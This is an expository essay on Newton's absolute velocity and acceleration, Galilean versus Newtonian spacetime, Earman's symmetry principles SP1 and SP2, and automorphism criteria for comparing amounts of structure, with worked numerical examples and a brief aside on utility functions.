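# Which transformations count as redundancy: absolute velocity, Galilean spacetime and utility functions

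## What did Newton mean by absolute velocity and absolute acceleration?

Two descriptions are redundant when they differ in form but describe the same situation, as "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is south of Paris" do. In physics the disputed cases come from symmetries, which are changes that leave a theory's laws unchanged. The standard example is absolute velocity, a body's velocity through space itself rather than relative to the ground, a ship or a star. Isaac Newton (1642–1727) assumed that every body has an absolute velocity. His laws of motion hold whatever its value, and most philosophers of physics have since dropped it from their account of what his mechanics requires, though they have mostly kept absolute acceleration. A related question arises in decision theory, the study of rational choice, which represents what an agent wants by a utility function. If two possible histories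 differ only by a symmetry, it is unclear whether an agent could have a reason to prefer one of them, or whether they are really two different histories.

### Absolute space

Newton set out his view in a Scholium, or explanatory note, just before the laws of motion in the *Principia* of 1687 (Newton 1999, translated by I. Bernard Cohen and Anne Whitman). He distinguished absolute time, which flows uniformly whatever happens in it, from the relative time that people measure by days and years. He also distinguished absolute space, which always remains homogeneous and immovable, from relative spaces, which people pick out by reference to some body. A relative space, such as the interior of a ship, moves when that body moves. He defined absolute motion as a body's passage from one part of absolute space to another.

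Every body therefore has exactly one true velocity at a time, and Newton used the example of a sailor on a ship to show how to calculate it. Suppose that the part of the Earth under the ship is truly moving east at 10,010 units, that the wind carries the ship west at 10 units, and that the sailor walks east along the deck at 1 unit. The sailor then moves west relative to the Earth at 9 units, and east through absolute space at 10,001. A passenger with a good clock could check the sailor's speed relative to the Earth, but nobody could measure the sailor's speed through absolute space because, as Newton conceded, the senses cannot perceive the parts of absolute space.

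In modern notation, let x(t) be a body's position in absolute space at absolute time t. Its absolute velocity v is the rate at which x changes, and its absolute acceleration a is the rate at which v changes. Defining v requires a fact about whether the body is in the same place now as it was a minute ago. Distances between bodies at a single moment don't determine this, but absolute space does, because its parts persist and never shift.

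### A boost in numbers

Newton's second law, in its modern form, equates the force on a body with its mass times its acceleration. For example, suppose a spring connects two bodies on a straight line, A of 2 kg and B of 3 kg. The spring has a natural length of 1 m and pulls with 60 newtons for every metre of stretch. At time 0, A is at rest in absolute space, and B is 1.2 m to its right and moving right at 2 m/s. The spring is stretched by 0.2 m, so it pulls each body towards the other with 12 newtons. A accelerates to the right at 6 m/s² and B to the left at 4 m/s².

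A boost adds the same constant velocity to every body in the system. Here is the effect of a boost of 10 m/s to the right, with rightward quantities positive:

| Quantity at time 0 | Original history | Boosted history |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of A | 0 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Velocity of B | 2 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Total kinetic energy | 6 J | 316 J |
| Distance from A to B | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Velocity of B relative to A | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
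| Pull of the spring on each body | 12 N | 12 N |
| Acceleration of A | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Acceleration of B | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

At time t, each body in the boosted history is 10t metres further to the right than in the original. After half a second, for example, both are 5 m further along. The distance between them is therefore the same in both histories at every moment, and so are the stretch and pull of the spring. The accelerations are also the same, because adding a constant to a velocity doesn't affect its rate of change. So if force equals mass times acceleration throughout the original history, it also does throughout the boosted one.

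The laws also allow the large change in kinetic energy, because they require only that the total of kinetic energy and energy in the spring stay constant within a history. The total is 7.2 J throughout the original history and 317.2 J throughout the boosted one, and both values are equally consistent with the laws.

Newton stated this result generally in Corollary V to the laws of motion. Bodies enclosed in a space, such as a ship's cabin, move in the same way relative to one another whether the space is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, provided that it does not rotate. Newton argued that collisions arise from the sums and differences of the bodies' motions (*Excerpts from Newton's Principia*, in Andrew Motte's older translation). These are the same in both cases, so by the second law the effects are the same too. Like Galileo before him, he cited what happens aboard a ship as confirmation.

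Saunders (2013), in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, pointed out that Corollary V follows from the laws only with a premise that Newton left unstated, namely that forces do not depend on absolute position or absolute velocity. Suppose that absolute space exerted a drag of half a newton for every metre per second of a body's speed through it. In the original history, there would be no drag on A at time 0, because A is at rest. In the boosted history, the drag would be 5 newtons backwards, and A's acceleration would drop from 6 to 3.5 m/s². Anyone with a spring and a stopwatch could then work out the laboratory's absolute speed. The forces that Newton used satisfy the premise, since gravity depends on the distances between bodies, and air resistance depends on velocity relative to the air.

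DiSalle, in *Newton on the relativity of motion and the method of mathematical physics*, traced the result to a manuscript of 1684, in which Newton listed it among the laws and applied it to the whole solar system. The planets move in the same way relative to one another whether their common centre of gravity is at rest or moves uniformly. The laws imply that this centre does not accelerate, but they don't determine whether it is at rest. To place it at rest in Book 3 of the *Principia*, Newton had to add a separate hypothesis that the centre of the system of the world is immovable. In the passage that Saunders quotes, he supported this hypothesis by saying that everybody accepted it.

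### The bucket and the globes

Newton did not think acceleration through absolute space was idle in the same way. His reasons are easier to follow if we know that he was arguing against René Descartes, whose physics was the main rival to his own. Descartes agreed that each body has a single true state of motion, but tried to define it by means of other bodies. He held that a body truly moves when it passes from the vicinity of the bodies that touch it to the vicinity of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Views on Space, Time, and Motion* interprets the Scholium as containing five arguments against definitions of this kind, the last of which is the famous bucket. Newton was arguing about what true motion consists in, since both sides already accepted that it exists.

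In the fourth argument, no force acts on one body, while forces accelerate everything around it at 4 m/s². The body then accelerates at 4 m/s² relative to its surroundings. If the acceleration in the second law were acceleration relative to nearby bodies, the law would be false for this body.

In Newton's bucket experiment, an experimenter hangs a pail from a long cord, turns it until the cord is tightly twisted, fills it with water and sets it spinning the other way. At first the pail turns but the water does not, so the water's motion relative to the pail is at its greatest while its surface is flat. The pail gradually drags the water round, and the water sinks in the middle and climbs the sides. Once the water turns as fast as the pail, it no longer moves relative to the pail, yet its surface is at its most concave. Newton reported having seen this himself. The water's motion relative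 to the pail therefore cannot be what makes it climb the sides.

The water also climbs by a definite amount. If the pail has radius R and turns at ω radians per second, the water at the rim ends up ω²R²/2g higher than at the centre, where g is the acceleration of free fall. With a radius of 15 cm and one turn per second, the difference is about 4.5 cm. Newton argued that although the water has countless rates of rotation relative to other bodies, only one rotation matters mechanically, because the water has only one surface. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Absolute and Relational Space and Motion* points out a small gap in the case against Descartes. The air above the water also touches it, and relative to the air the water does start at rest and end up moving. Slight changes to the set-up would close the gap.

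Newton's two globes do a different job. They come after the five arguments, where he asks how anyone could find out a true motion when absolute space is invisible. A cord connects two balls that revolve about their common centre of gravity. Let each ball have a mass m of 2 kg, let the cord be 1 m long, so that each ball circles at a radius r of 0.5 m, and let them turn at 3 radians per second, roughly one turn every two seconds. Each ball accelerates towards the centre at ω²r, or 4.5 m/s², and the cord has to supply the force:

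T = mω²r = 2 × 9 × 0.5 = 9 newtons.

Someone who measured a tension of 9 newtons could calculate from it that the balls rotate at 3 radians per second. The tension is the same for both directions of rotation, so Newton proposed finding the direction by pushing on opposite faces of the two balls. If the pushes raise the rotation to 4 radians per second, the tension rises to 16 newtons, and the pushes must have been on the trailing faces. If they slow it to 2 radians per second, the tension falls to 4 newtons, and the pushes must have been on the leading faces. He added that this would work even in an immense vacuum with nothing else to compare the balls with. If the balls did not rotate there, the tension would be zero. The balls stay 1 m apart in all these cases, so no one could tell from a complete record of the distances between bodies whether the cord was slack or taut.

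The bucket is a real experiment, but Newton carried it out on the Earth and under the stars, so it excludes only the water's immediate surroundings as the standard of rotation. The physicist Ernst Mach later held, as DiSalle recounts, that the law of inertia has meaning only as a description of motion relative to the fixed stars and the Earth's rotation. An experiment with the globes in an otherwise empty universe could refute Mach's view, but nobody can carry it out. The globes therefore show only what follows from Newton's laws if the laws still hold in such a universe.

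Boosting both balls by 10 m/s leaves the tension in the cord at 9 newtons, but speeding up their rotation by a third raises it to 16. In Newton's theory, absolute velocity makes no difference to what bodies do among themselves, while absolute acceleration generally does (an exception is an acceleration that all the bodies share equally, the subject of Newton's Corollary VI). This is puzzling, because Newton explained both quantities as motion relative to the same absolute space and defined absolute acceleration in terms of absolute velocity.

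George Berkeley objected in 1721 that the laws of motion and their theorems hold without any calculation of absolute motion. DiSalle argues that Newton kept absolute space because the law of inertia presupposes a distinction between uniform straight-line motion and all other motion, and nobody at the time could describe a structure that supported this distinction without also distinguishing uniform motion from rest. Galilean spacetime does this, but it was only developed in the twentieth century.

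### Groups, orbits and utility

The boost by 10 m/s belongs to a family of boosts, one for every velocity u. These boosts form a group, meaning a set of reversible changes that contains the change that does nothing, the inverse of each member and every combination of members. A boost by zero does nothing, a boost by −u undoes a boost by u, and a boost by u followed by a boost by w is a boost by u + w. The boosts of 10 m/s or less do not form a group, because two of them in succession can add up to a boost of 20 m/s.

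The orbit of a history consists of all the histories that the transformations in the group can turn it into. For the spring, it contains one history for each u, in which A starts at u and B at u + 2. A symmetry group always sorts histories into classes that do not overlap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* explains, and the conditions on a group guarantee this. The group includes the do-nothing change, so each history belongs to its own orbit. It includes inverses, so if one history leads to another, the second leads back to the first. It includes combinations, so any history that can be reached in two steps can also be reached in one.

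An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The distance of 1.2 m, the relative velocity of 2 m/s, the force of 12 newtons and the two accelerations are invariant under boosts, but the velocities and the kinetic energy are not. Quotienting by a group means treating each orbit as a single state, so that only invariants remain. After quotienting by boosts, B is still receding from A at 2 m/s, but there is no longer an answer to whether A is at rest. A physicist can still calculate with any convenient member of the orbit, such as the one whose centre of mass is at rest, with A at −1.2 m/s and B at 0.8 m/s. Quotienting by any group is mathematically possible, so the mathematics alone doesn't settle whether the histories on an orbit really are one situation.

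A utility function U assigns a number to each possible history h. An agent is usually unsure which history an action would bring about, and so weights the numbers by their probabilities. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h),

where the sum runs over all the possible histories, and U represents the agent's preferences if the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. A 70% chance of a history worth 10, with a history worth 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 7 and beats a certain 6. Nothing in this definition prevents U from depending on absolute velocity. It could equal A's speed at time 0, in which case the original spring history is worth 0 and the boosted one 10. It could instead depend only on how far the spring ever stretches, and then it is an invariant under boosts and the agent is indifferent between the two histories. Indifference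 is compatible with there being two histories, which the agent happens to rank equally. If the two descriptions are redundant, there is only one history, and it can have only one utility.

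## What do Earman's two symmetry principles say, and why accept them?

Mathematically, one can quotient by any group, so someone who wants to discard absolute velocity needs a reason to choose the boosts. The philosopher of physics John Earman proposed a general test in *World Enough and Space-Time* (1989). It compares the transformations that preserve the structure of spacetime with those that preserve the laws of motion. Earman held that a theory is defective if the two groups differ, and that the kind of defect depends on which group contains transformations the other lacks.

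### Two kinds of symmetry

Earman treated a theory as a set of models, each of which describes one complete history that the laws allow. Bryan Roberts, in *Philosophy of Symmetry*, sets out the ingredients of a model as

(M, A₁, A₂, …, P₁, P₂, …).

Here M is a manifold, a smooth collection of points that each stand for a place at a time. On its own, M has no distances, durations or standard of rest. The absolute objects A₁, A₂, … supply these and are the same in every model. The dynamic objects P₁, P₂, … describe the matter, such as the paths of the two bodies on the spring.

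Let φ be a smooth and reversible map of M onto itself. Earman's definitions differ in what φ moves:

- φ is a spacetime symmetry if moving the absolute objects by φ leaves every one of them as it was.
- φ is a dynamical symmetry if moving only the matter by φ, while the absolute objects stay in place, always turns a model into a model.

John Roberts (2008), in *A Puzzle about Laws, Symmetries and Measurability*, gives essentially the same definition in terms of possible worlds. A dynamical symmetry is a transformation that never takes a world in which the laws are true to one in which they are false.

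Earman's two principles are then:

- **SP1:** Any dynamical symmetry of a theory is a spacetime symmetry of that theory.
- **SP2:** Any spacetime symmetry of a theory is a dynamical symmetry of that theory.

Neither principle follows from the definitions alone, because the first definition doesn't involve the laws and the second doesn't restrict what φ would do to the absolute objects.

### Too much structure, or too little

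Newton's mechanics in Newtonian spacetime violates SP1. A boost of 10 m/s to the right takes the point at position x and time t to position x + 10t at the same time. Given Newton's unstated premise about forces, the boost turns every lawful history into another lawful one, as it did with the two bodies on the spring, so it is a dynamical symmetry. But it is not a spacetime symmetry, because it does not preserve the standard of rest. It takes the path of a body at rest in absolute space, say x = 3, to x = 3 + 10t, which is the path of a body moving at 10 m/s.

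If the laws depended on the standard of rest, changing how matter moves relative to it would turn some lawful histories into unlawful ones. No boost does this, so the standard of rest is surplus structure. Belot's *Symmetry and Equivalence* (2013) uses Newton's absolute space as the standard example of such structure. The remedy is to delete the standard of rest and keep the rest of the geometry, which gives Galilean spacetime. This argument from economy gives a reason to prefer the theory without absolute rest, but it doesn't prove that absolute rest doesn't exist.

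For SP2, Belot imagines a theory of a single particle that oscillates about the origin of a plane. The theorist refuses to admit that the origin is special or to put anything there, such as a body or a field. Suppose the particle moves along a line through the origin, and the law sets its acceleration in m/s² equal to −x, where x is its position in metres. When the particle is at 1 m, its acceleration is −1 m/s². If we shift the whole history by 5 m, the particle is at 6 m with the same acceleration, but the law requires −6 m/s². The shift preserves all the structure that the theorist has admitted, since all points of the plane are supposed to be alike, yet it turns a lawful history into an unlawful one. Belot regards this as a kind of cheating, because the law uses a special point that the theorist won't acknowledge.

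The theorist could restore SP2 by admitting the special point as an absolute object, in which case the shift is no longer a spacetime symmetry. Another way is to put a post at the origin and let the acceleration depend on the distance from the post. The shift then moves the post to 5 m too, so the particle at 6 m is still 1 m away from it and an acceleration of −1 is correct.

Both principles concern the match between laws and spacetime, so neither condemns absolute rest as such. Recall the imaginary drag on bodies that move through absolute space. For boosts, the four combinations come out as follows:

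| | Newtonian spacetime | Galilean spacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's laws without drag | SP1 fails: boosts preserve the laws but not the standard of rest | Both hold: boosts preserve the laws and the spacetime |
| Newton's laws with drag | Both hold: boosts preserve neither the laws nor the standard of rest | SP2 fails: boosts preserve the spacetime but not the laws |

If physicists discovered such a drag, Newtonian spacetime would be the right choice and Galilean spacetime would have too little structure.

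SP2 has an older use, which *Some Philosophical Prehistory of the (Earman-Norton) Hole Argument* (2018) traces to the philosopher Howard Stein and to a 1977 chapter by Earman. Suppose that spacetime had absolute time and distances at each moment, but no standard of straight motion. A map that does nothing before noon and afterwards moves everything sideways by a gradually increasing amount preserves the distances at each moment, so it is a spacetime symmetry. SP2 then implies that the map takes solutions to solutions, whatever the laws are. Two lawful histories can therefore be identical until noon and differ afterwards, so no laws set in this spacetime could be deterministic.

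When both principles hold, a spacetime has "just the right amount" of structure, as *Same-diff?* (2021) puts it, for treating symmetry-related histories as one possibility. In Newtonian spacetime, one of the two spring histories begins with a body at rest and the other does not, so they differ in absolute velocity, a quantity the theory includes. In Galilean spacetime, they agree on every distance, duration and acceleration, and differ only in which points of spacetime the bodies pass through. Someone who denies that such a difference alone is real can conclude that the two descriptions are redundant, but SP1 and SP2 don't settle whether it is real.

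### Making the background explicit

The principles are hard to apply when an equation depends on structure that nobody has written down. In *Natural Theories*, Weatherall and March (2025) deal with this by defining a class of natural equations. Roughly, a natural equation comes with a uniform rule for writing it on any smooth manifold, and moving one of its solutions by a smooth map always gives another solution. Many equations in physics are not natural as they stand. Weatherall and March "naturalise" such an equation by adding the background structure it depends on as a further variable, which the smooth map moves along with the others.

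The law for Belot's particle, acceleration = −x, fails the test because its solutions no longer satisfy it after a shift of 5 m. A first step towards naturalising the law is to write acceleration = −(x − c), where c is the position of the special point. The shift now takes x from 1 to 6 and c from 0 to 5, so the law still gives an acceleration of −1. The shift is still not a dynamical symmetry, because a symmetry has to leave non-dynamical quantities, such as c, unchanged. *The Meaning and Facets of ‘Symmetry’ in Physics* (2026) distinguishes symmetry from covariance, in which a transformation changes the equation along with its solutions. Writing more non-dynamical quantities into a theory can enlarge the group of covariance transformations, but it leaves the symmetry group the same.

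SP2 holds automatically for a naturalised theory. Let A be the background and P the matter. Naturalness guarantees that if P is a solution relative to A, then φ(P) is a solution relative to φ(A). If φ is a spacetime symmetry, φ(A) is just A, so φ(P) is a solution relative to A and φ is a dynamical symmetry. This result depends partly on the definitions, since Weatherall and March count a map as a spacetime symmetry when it preserves whatever background they used to naturalise the equation. They leave open whether all such background counts as spacetime structure.

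SP1 has no such guarantee, because one can always add more background than an equation needs. Weatherall and March therefore use it as a test for excess background. If a map preserves the equation but not the background, a weaker background would have been enough.

Their example is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism without charges or currents, to which they add a background metric, the structure that fixes lengths and durations. Doubling the extent of a light wave in both space and time changes a wavelength of 1 m to 2 m and makes each cycle take twice as long, so the wave still travels at the speed of light and satisfies Maxwell's equations. The doubling is a dynamical symmetry, but SP1 fails because the doubling also multiplies the metric by a constant and so is not a spacetime symmetry.

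Weatherall and March see no harm in this breach, because the extra symmetry generally disappears once the theory includes charged matter. A hydrogen atom, for instance, has a definite size, and the laws do not allow an otherwise identical atom twice as large. Since the full theory needs the metric, it makes sense to keep the metric when studying light alone. They argue that SP1 matters more when the equations include all the fundamental laws, because a breach then implies that no physical system could ever depend on the extra structure. Even then, they think economy is the only reason to drop that structure. They regard a failure of SP2 as worse, since it leaves the equation ambiguous until someone specifies the missing background.

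The case against absolute rest therefore depends on how much of physics the laws cover. If Newton's laws and his kinds of force were the whole of physics, nothing would have the role that charged matter has in Maxwell's theory.

### Conditions of adequacy or truths of meaning?

Earman called SP1 and SP2 "conditions of adequacy on theories of motion". On this view, a theory can violate them but is worse for doing so. According to Sus (2023), in *What spacetime does*, the intended procedure is to start with a guess about the structure of spacetime and use the principles to refine it. The guess needs some content apart from the principles, or justifying them would be circular.

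Some philosophers think the connection is much closer. On the philosopher Harvey Brown's dynamical approach, spacetime has the geometry it does because of how matter behaves. *Fundamentality and the Dynamical Approach to Relativity* (Pooley 2023) quotes Brown's description of the metric of Minkowski spacetime, the spacetime of special relativity, as "no more than a codification of the behaviour of rods and clocks". If spacetime structure only summarises the symmetries of the laws, its symmetries can hardly differ from theirs. Wayne Myrvold calls the connection analytic, meaning true by virtue of what the words mean. Myrvold argues that when we say some bodies move freely while forces push others off their natural paths, we state a fact about both the dynamics and spacetime. Bryan Roberts finds similar conclusions in work by Pablo Acuña and Eleanor Knox.

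Acuña and Read (2026), in *Qualification and explanation in the dynamical/geometrical debate*, call a theory well-tuned if it satisfies both principles. They distinguish two claims. The stronger is that a mismatch between the symmetries is impossible in any world. The weaker is that a mismatch is impossible given the laws of a well-tuned theory, though it could occur in worlds with other laws. They suggest that Brown holds the stronger view about special relativity and the weaker one about general relativity, where he takes the metric to be one more physical field and its agreement with the symmetries of matter to be contingent.

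Acuña and Read's example of a mismatch uses the Klein–Gordon equation, which governs a field with a single number at each point of spacetime. One term contains the field's second derivatives and the other its mass. Doubling a solution's size in space and time reduces the derivative term to a quarter of its value but leaves the mass term unchanged, so the equation no longer holds. Without the mass term, the stretched field is still a solution. In Minkowski spacetime, the equation with mass is well-tuned, while the massless equation breaches SP1. Both equations are mathematically sound, so Acuña and Read doubt that a mismatch is a logical flaw. A defender of the stronger view could reply that a world with only the massless field would lack the full structure of Minkowski spacetime, because nothing in it would fix a length.

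That reply assumes that we can identify the symmetries of the laws before we know the geometry, which Pooley argues is harder than it looks. The equations of Newtonian gravity, written in coordinates, can be read in two ways. If the symbols for the gravitational force represent an ordinary vector field, the equations' symmetry group is the Galilean group. If they represent part of the structure that distinguishes straight paths from curved ones, the group is larger. The equations alone do not determine which reading is correct. Pooley thinks the dynamical approach works best for someone who regards laws as the simplest summary of what happens, and who can then define the symmetries by the coordinates in which that summary is simplest.

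Pooley prefers the opposite order of explanation. If the laws relate matter to spacetime structure and to no other fixed structure, they have all the symmetries of that structure, which gives SP2. The laws may use only part of the spacetime structure. Their symmetry group is then larger than that of the full structure, which is a reason to look for a formulation with less structure. Weatherall and March found the same asymmetry between the two principles.

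Sus rejects the definitional reading for another reason. Calling the symmetries of the laws "spacetime symmetries" does not explain what they have to do with the distances and durations we measure. Sus starts instead from measurement, following the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. To find out whether two distant tables are equally long, we carry a ruler from one to the other. This works only if the journey leaves the ruler's length unchanged, so the laws that hold the ruler together must be the same in both places. Moving the ruler changes its relations to other bodies but nothing within it. Likewise, passengers in a ship's cabin cannot detect a boost of the cabin with instruments inside it, but people on the shore can.

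Sus proposes that spacetime symmetries are dynamical symmetries of this kind. For an outside observer to detect the change, the device and the system it measures must share the symmetry, so the geometry found with rulers and clocks should match the laws of matter in general. The proposal has gaps, some of which Sus acknowledges. It relies on a convention about which systems measure geometry, and Sus leaves the full proof to later work. It also justifies SP1 only for symmetries that resemble moving a ruler, and it is doubtful whether changing the phase of every quantum wave by the same amount does.

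Bryan Roberts argues that both principles can fail, and so cannot be true by definition. His counterexample to SP1 comes from general relativity, in which most realistic spacetimes have no symmetries. A theory of matter in such a spacetime still needs time translations, which carry a state at one time to a state at another, and Roberts's definition counts these as dynamical symmetries. This doesn't refute SP1 as Earman meant it, because on his definition a time translation would have to move the matter forward in time while leaving the uneven geometry in place. The result would generally violate the laws, so the translation would generally not be a dynamical symmetry.

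Other problems for SP1 also depend on how a dynamical symmetry is defined. *Rethinking Symmetry Principles and Partial Observables With Reference Frames* (2024) argues that SP1 rests on a tacit assumption that all the fields in a theory interact. Suppose a world contained two kinds of matter that never affected each other. Shifting one kind by 5 m but not the other would turn solutions of the theory into solutions, but no spacetime symmetry moves only one kind of matter. Earman's definition excludes this case because it requires the same φ to move all the matter.

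Roberts's counterexamples to SP2 are closer to actual physics. Minkowski spacetime has no built-in direction of time, so reversing time preserves its structure. Yet the weak interaction, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, violates time-reversal symmetry. A physicist could restore SP2 by adding a direction of time to spacetime, and Roberts favours this response. But it needs an argument, because the physicist could instead keep Minkowski spacetime and give up SP2. Roberts sees no contradiction in giving it up, though there would be one if SP2 were true by definition. He agrees with Earman that SP2 is a condition of adequacy, since attempts to restore it have usually led to useful revisions of a theory.

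## How can acceleration be absolute when velocity is not?

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and we can know how much a velocity has changed without knowing what it was. We can therefore give up absolute velocity and keep absolute acceleration. Suppose a ship passes a lighthouse at a steady 5 m/s, and one physicist treats the lighthouse as at rest while another treats the ship as at rest. As with the boosted spring, they disagree by 5 m/s about every velocity but agree about every change in velocity. Anyone whose standard of rest moves uniformly relative to the lighthouse gets the same accelerations. Galilean spacetime keeps what all these standards have in common without selecting one.

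### The pieces of the two spacetimes

Both spacetimes start from the bare manifold M, whose points are called events. Weatherall (2015), in *Categories and the Foundations of Classical Field Theories*, follows Earman in adding the remaining structure piece by piece.

The temporal metric, written tₐ, gives the duration from any event to any other. Events with no duration between them are simultaneous, so the temporal metric also divides M into slices, each of which is the whole of space at one moment. The subscript in tₐ shows what kind of quantity the metric is and doesn't stand for a number.

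The spatial metric, hᵃᵇ, gives distances and angles within a slice, but no distance between events in different slices. If someone claps twice, a minute apart, the temporal metric gives the time between the claps, but neither metric determines the spatial distance between them.

One can picture the slices as a stack of blank cards, with time running upwards. The two metrics fix the geometry of each card and the spacing between cards, but any card could slide sideways without affecting either. The derivative operator, ∇, removes most of this freedom. It gives the rate at which an arrow changes along a path through spacetime, and a path is straight if, by this measure, its own direction never changes. Paths are like needles through the stack, and ∇ determines which needles are straight. Sliding each card 1 mm further than the card below tilts the needles but keeps the straight ones straight,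 whereas increasing the step from card to card bends them.

The connection ∇ must be compatible with the two metrics, so carrying an arrow along a path without turning it never changes its duration or length. It must also be flat, which means an arrow carried this way around a closed loop comes back unchanged.

Newtonian spacetime has one more piece, a vector field ξᵃ that marks rest. It places an arrow at every event, pointing to the same place one unit of time later. The field satisfies ξᵃtₐ = 1, so every arrow spans one unit of time, and ∇ₐξᵇ = 0, so the arrows are all parallel. Joined end to end, the arrows form lines. Rodrigues, de Souza and Bozhkov (1995), in *The Mathematical Structure of Newtonian Spacetime*, define two events as being in the same place if they lie on the same line. In the stack of cards, ξᵃ singles out one family of parallel needles as upright.

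The two spacetimes are then:

- Newtonian spacetime: (M, tₐ, hᵃᵇ, ∇, ξᵃ)
- Galilean spacetime: (M, tₐ, hᵃᵇ, ∇)

### Straight and curved worldlines

A body's history is a path, called its worldline, that crosses each slice at most once. Its 4-velocity at an event is an arrow along the worldline that spans one unit of time. Weatherall (2017), in *Classical Spacetime Structure*, uses these arrows to explain why Galilean spacetime has absolute accelerations but no absolute velocities.

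A 4-velocity points from one slice to another, and Galilean spacetime has no distances between slices, so the arrow has a duration but no length in metres and doesn't give a speed. Subtracting one 4-velocity from another cancels the durations and leaves an arrow within a slice, which does have a length. Subtracting an observer's 4-velocity from a body's gives the body's velocity relative to that observer. Subtracting ξᵃ would give its absolute velocity, but only Newtonian spacetime contains ξᵃ. A body's acceleration is its later 4-velocity minus its earlier one, divided by the time between them, in the limit as that time goes to zero. This calculation requires no observer or standard of rest, but it does require a way to compare arrows at different events, which ∇ provides.

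For example, suppose two bodies, P and Q, move along a line. Nothing pushes P, but an engine pushes Q. Relative to the lighthouse, their positions in metres after t seconds are x = 3 + 2t for P and x = 2t² for Q. Relative to the ship, which moves to the right at 5 m/s, each position is x − 5t.

| | P from the lighthouse | P from the ship | Q from the lighthouse | Q from the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
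| Position at 0, 1 and 2 s (m) | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 0, −3 | 0, 2, 8 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Distance moved in each second (m) | 2, 2 | −3, −3 | 2, 6 | −3, 1 |
| Change from one second to the next (m) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The observers disagree about every distance moved and, during the first second, about the direction Q is travelling. They agree that P has no acceleration, so its worldline is straight, and that Q accelerates at 4 m/s², so its worldline is curved. Calculus gives the same acceleration for Q, since its velocity is 4t relative to the lighthouse and 4t − 5 relative to the ship, and both increase by 4 m/s every second.

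For an observer riding on Q, positions are y = x − 2t², so Q stays at 0 while P's position is 3 + 2t − 2t². P now seems to accelerate at −4 m/s², although nothing is pushing it. This apparent acceleration is the rate of change of velocity in the observer's coordinates, and it is as relative as velocity. Absolute acceleration in Galilean spacetime is vⁿ∇ₙvᵃ, the rate at which the 4-velocity v changes along the worldline, as measured by ∇. In Q's coordinates, ∇ adds a correction of 4 m/s² to every apparent acceleration. P's acceleration is then −4 + 4 = 0 and Q's is 0 + 4 = 4, as before.

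Newton's first law connects this geometry with experience by implying that a body follows a straight worldline when no force acts on it. The second law relates the force on a body to how its worldline curves. Weatherall argues that this law makes sense only if acceleration is absolute, since a force either acts on a body or doesn't, whoever is observing. Newton's law of gravitation also requires only the pieces of Galilean spacetime. Simultaneity and distance determine the force between two bodies, and the second law uses ∇ to determine how they respond, so neither law requires ξᵃ.

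The same account applies to the water in Newton's bucket. As the water turns, each part of it keeps changing direction, so its worldline is curved even when its speed is constant. The concave surface is therefore evidence that the water is accelerating, but it can't be used to work out the water's velocity through space.

### Which transformations preserve each spacetime?

A spacetime's automorphisms are its spacetime symmetries, the maps that preserve every piece of its structure. If x stands for the three coordinates of position relative to an unaccelerated observer, the automorphisms of Galilean spacetime are

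x′ = Rx + ut + a, t′ = t + b.

Here R is a fixed rotation, u a constant velocity, a a shift in space and b a shift in time. It takes three numbers to specify each of R, u and a, and one to specify b, so the group has ten parameters. Newtonian spacetime has the same automorphisms with u = 0:

x′ = Rx + a, t′ = t + b.

This group has seven parameters, because it contains no boosts.

A Galilean transformation adds b to every time, which leaves all durations unchanged. Two simultaneous events have the same t, so adding ut + a moves both by the same amount, and R doesn't affect the distance between them. Differentiating x′ twice with respect to time removes ut and a, so the new acceleration is R times the old one. R can change an acceleration's direction but not its size, so zero acceleration stays zero. The Galilean transformations therefore preserve tₐ, hᵃᵇ and ∇. But a body at rest, with constant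 x, ends up with velocity u, so they preserve ξᵃ only if u is zero.

Changing from the lighthouse to the ship is a Galilean transformation with u equal to −5 m/s. Changing to Q's point of view isn't one, because it requires a term in t², which the formula doesn't include. This change preserves durations and distances at each moment, but it turns P's straight worldline into a curve.

Other versions of the group differ. Saunders also includes mirror reflections and time reversal. *Axiomatization of Galilean Spacetime* (Ketland 2023) builds the spacetime without numbers, from three relations: one event lies between two others on a straight line, two events are simultaneous, and two distances within a slice are equal. These relations don't fix the metre or the second, so the group gains two parameters, one for rescaling lengths and one for rescaling times. If we double every length, Q's acceleration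 goes from 4 to 8 m/s², but P's is still zero. So even in this version, whether a body accelerates is absolute, and so is the ratio between two accelerations.

### Comparing amounts of structure

Newtonian spacetime has the same four pieces as Galilean spacetime and one more, so it seems obvious that it has more structure. But counting pieces is unreliable, because someone could list a redundant piece or combine two into one. Earman compared automorphisms instead: "As the [...] structure becomes richer, the symmetries become narrower." *On Automorphism Criteria for Comparing Amounts of Mathematical Structure* (Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall 2022) discusses the standard version of this idea, which is that an object X has at least as much structure as an object Y if and only if every automorphism of X is also an automorphism of Y. By this criterion, Newtonian spacetime has strictly more structure,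 because all its automorphisms are also automorphisms of Galilean spacetime, but the boosts are automorphisms only of Galilean spacetime.

Barrett and colleagues justify the criterion by what one structure can define. In their terms, X implicitly defines a feature if every automorphism of X preserves that feature. By the criterion, X has at least as much structure as Y exactly when X implicitly defines all the basic features of Y. Newtonian spacetime implicitly defines everything in Galilean spacetime. The converse fails, because a boost preserves all four pieces of Galilean spacetime but changes any standard of rest into a different one. Absolute velocity therefore cannot be defined from those four pieces, but absolute acceleration can, as vⁿ∇ₙvᵃ.

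The criterion has trouble with objects that have no symmetry. Barrett and colleagues take an L-shaped region of two-dimensional Minkowski spacetime, which is so irregular that only the map that leaves every point in place preserves it. By the criterion, no object with the same points could have more structure. Yet adding an orientation, a choice of which direction counts as clockwise, should increase the structure.

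The same difficulty arises for Galilean spacetime with one dimension of space. Suppose a region lasts two seconds and has a left-hand edge at rest relative to the lighthouse. It is 3 m wide for the first second and 1 m wide for the next. Any boost or shift would push part of the region past its edges, so only the do-nothing map is an automorphism. Adding a standard of rest, ξᵃ, leaves the automorphism group the same, so by the criterion the region has equal structure with and without it. But even if the region's edges already provide a standard of rest, a small patch away from the edges still differs depending on whether it has ξᵃ, and the automorphisms of the whole region don't reveal that difference.

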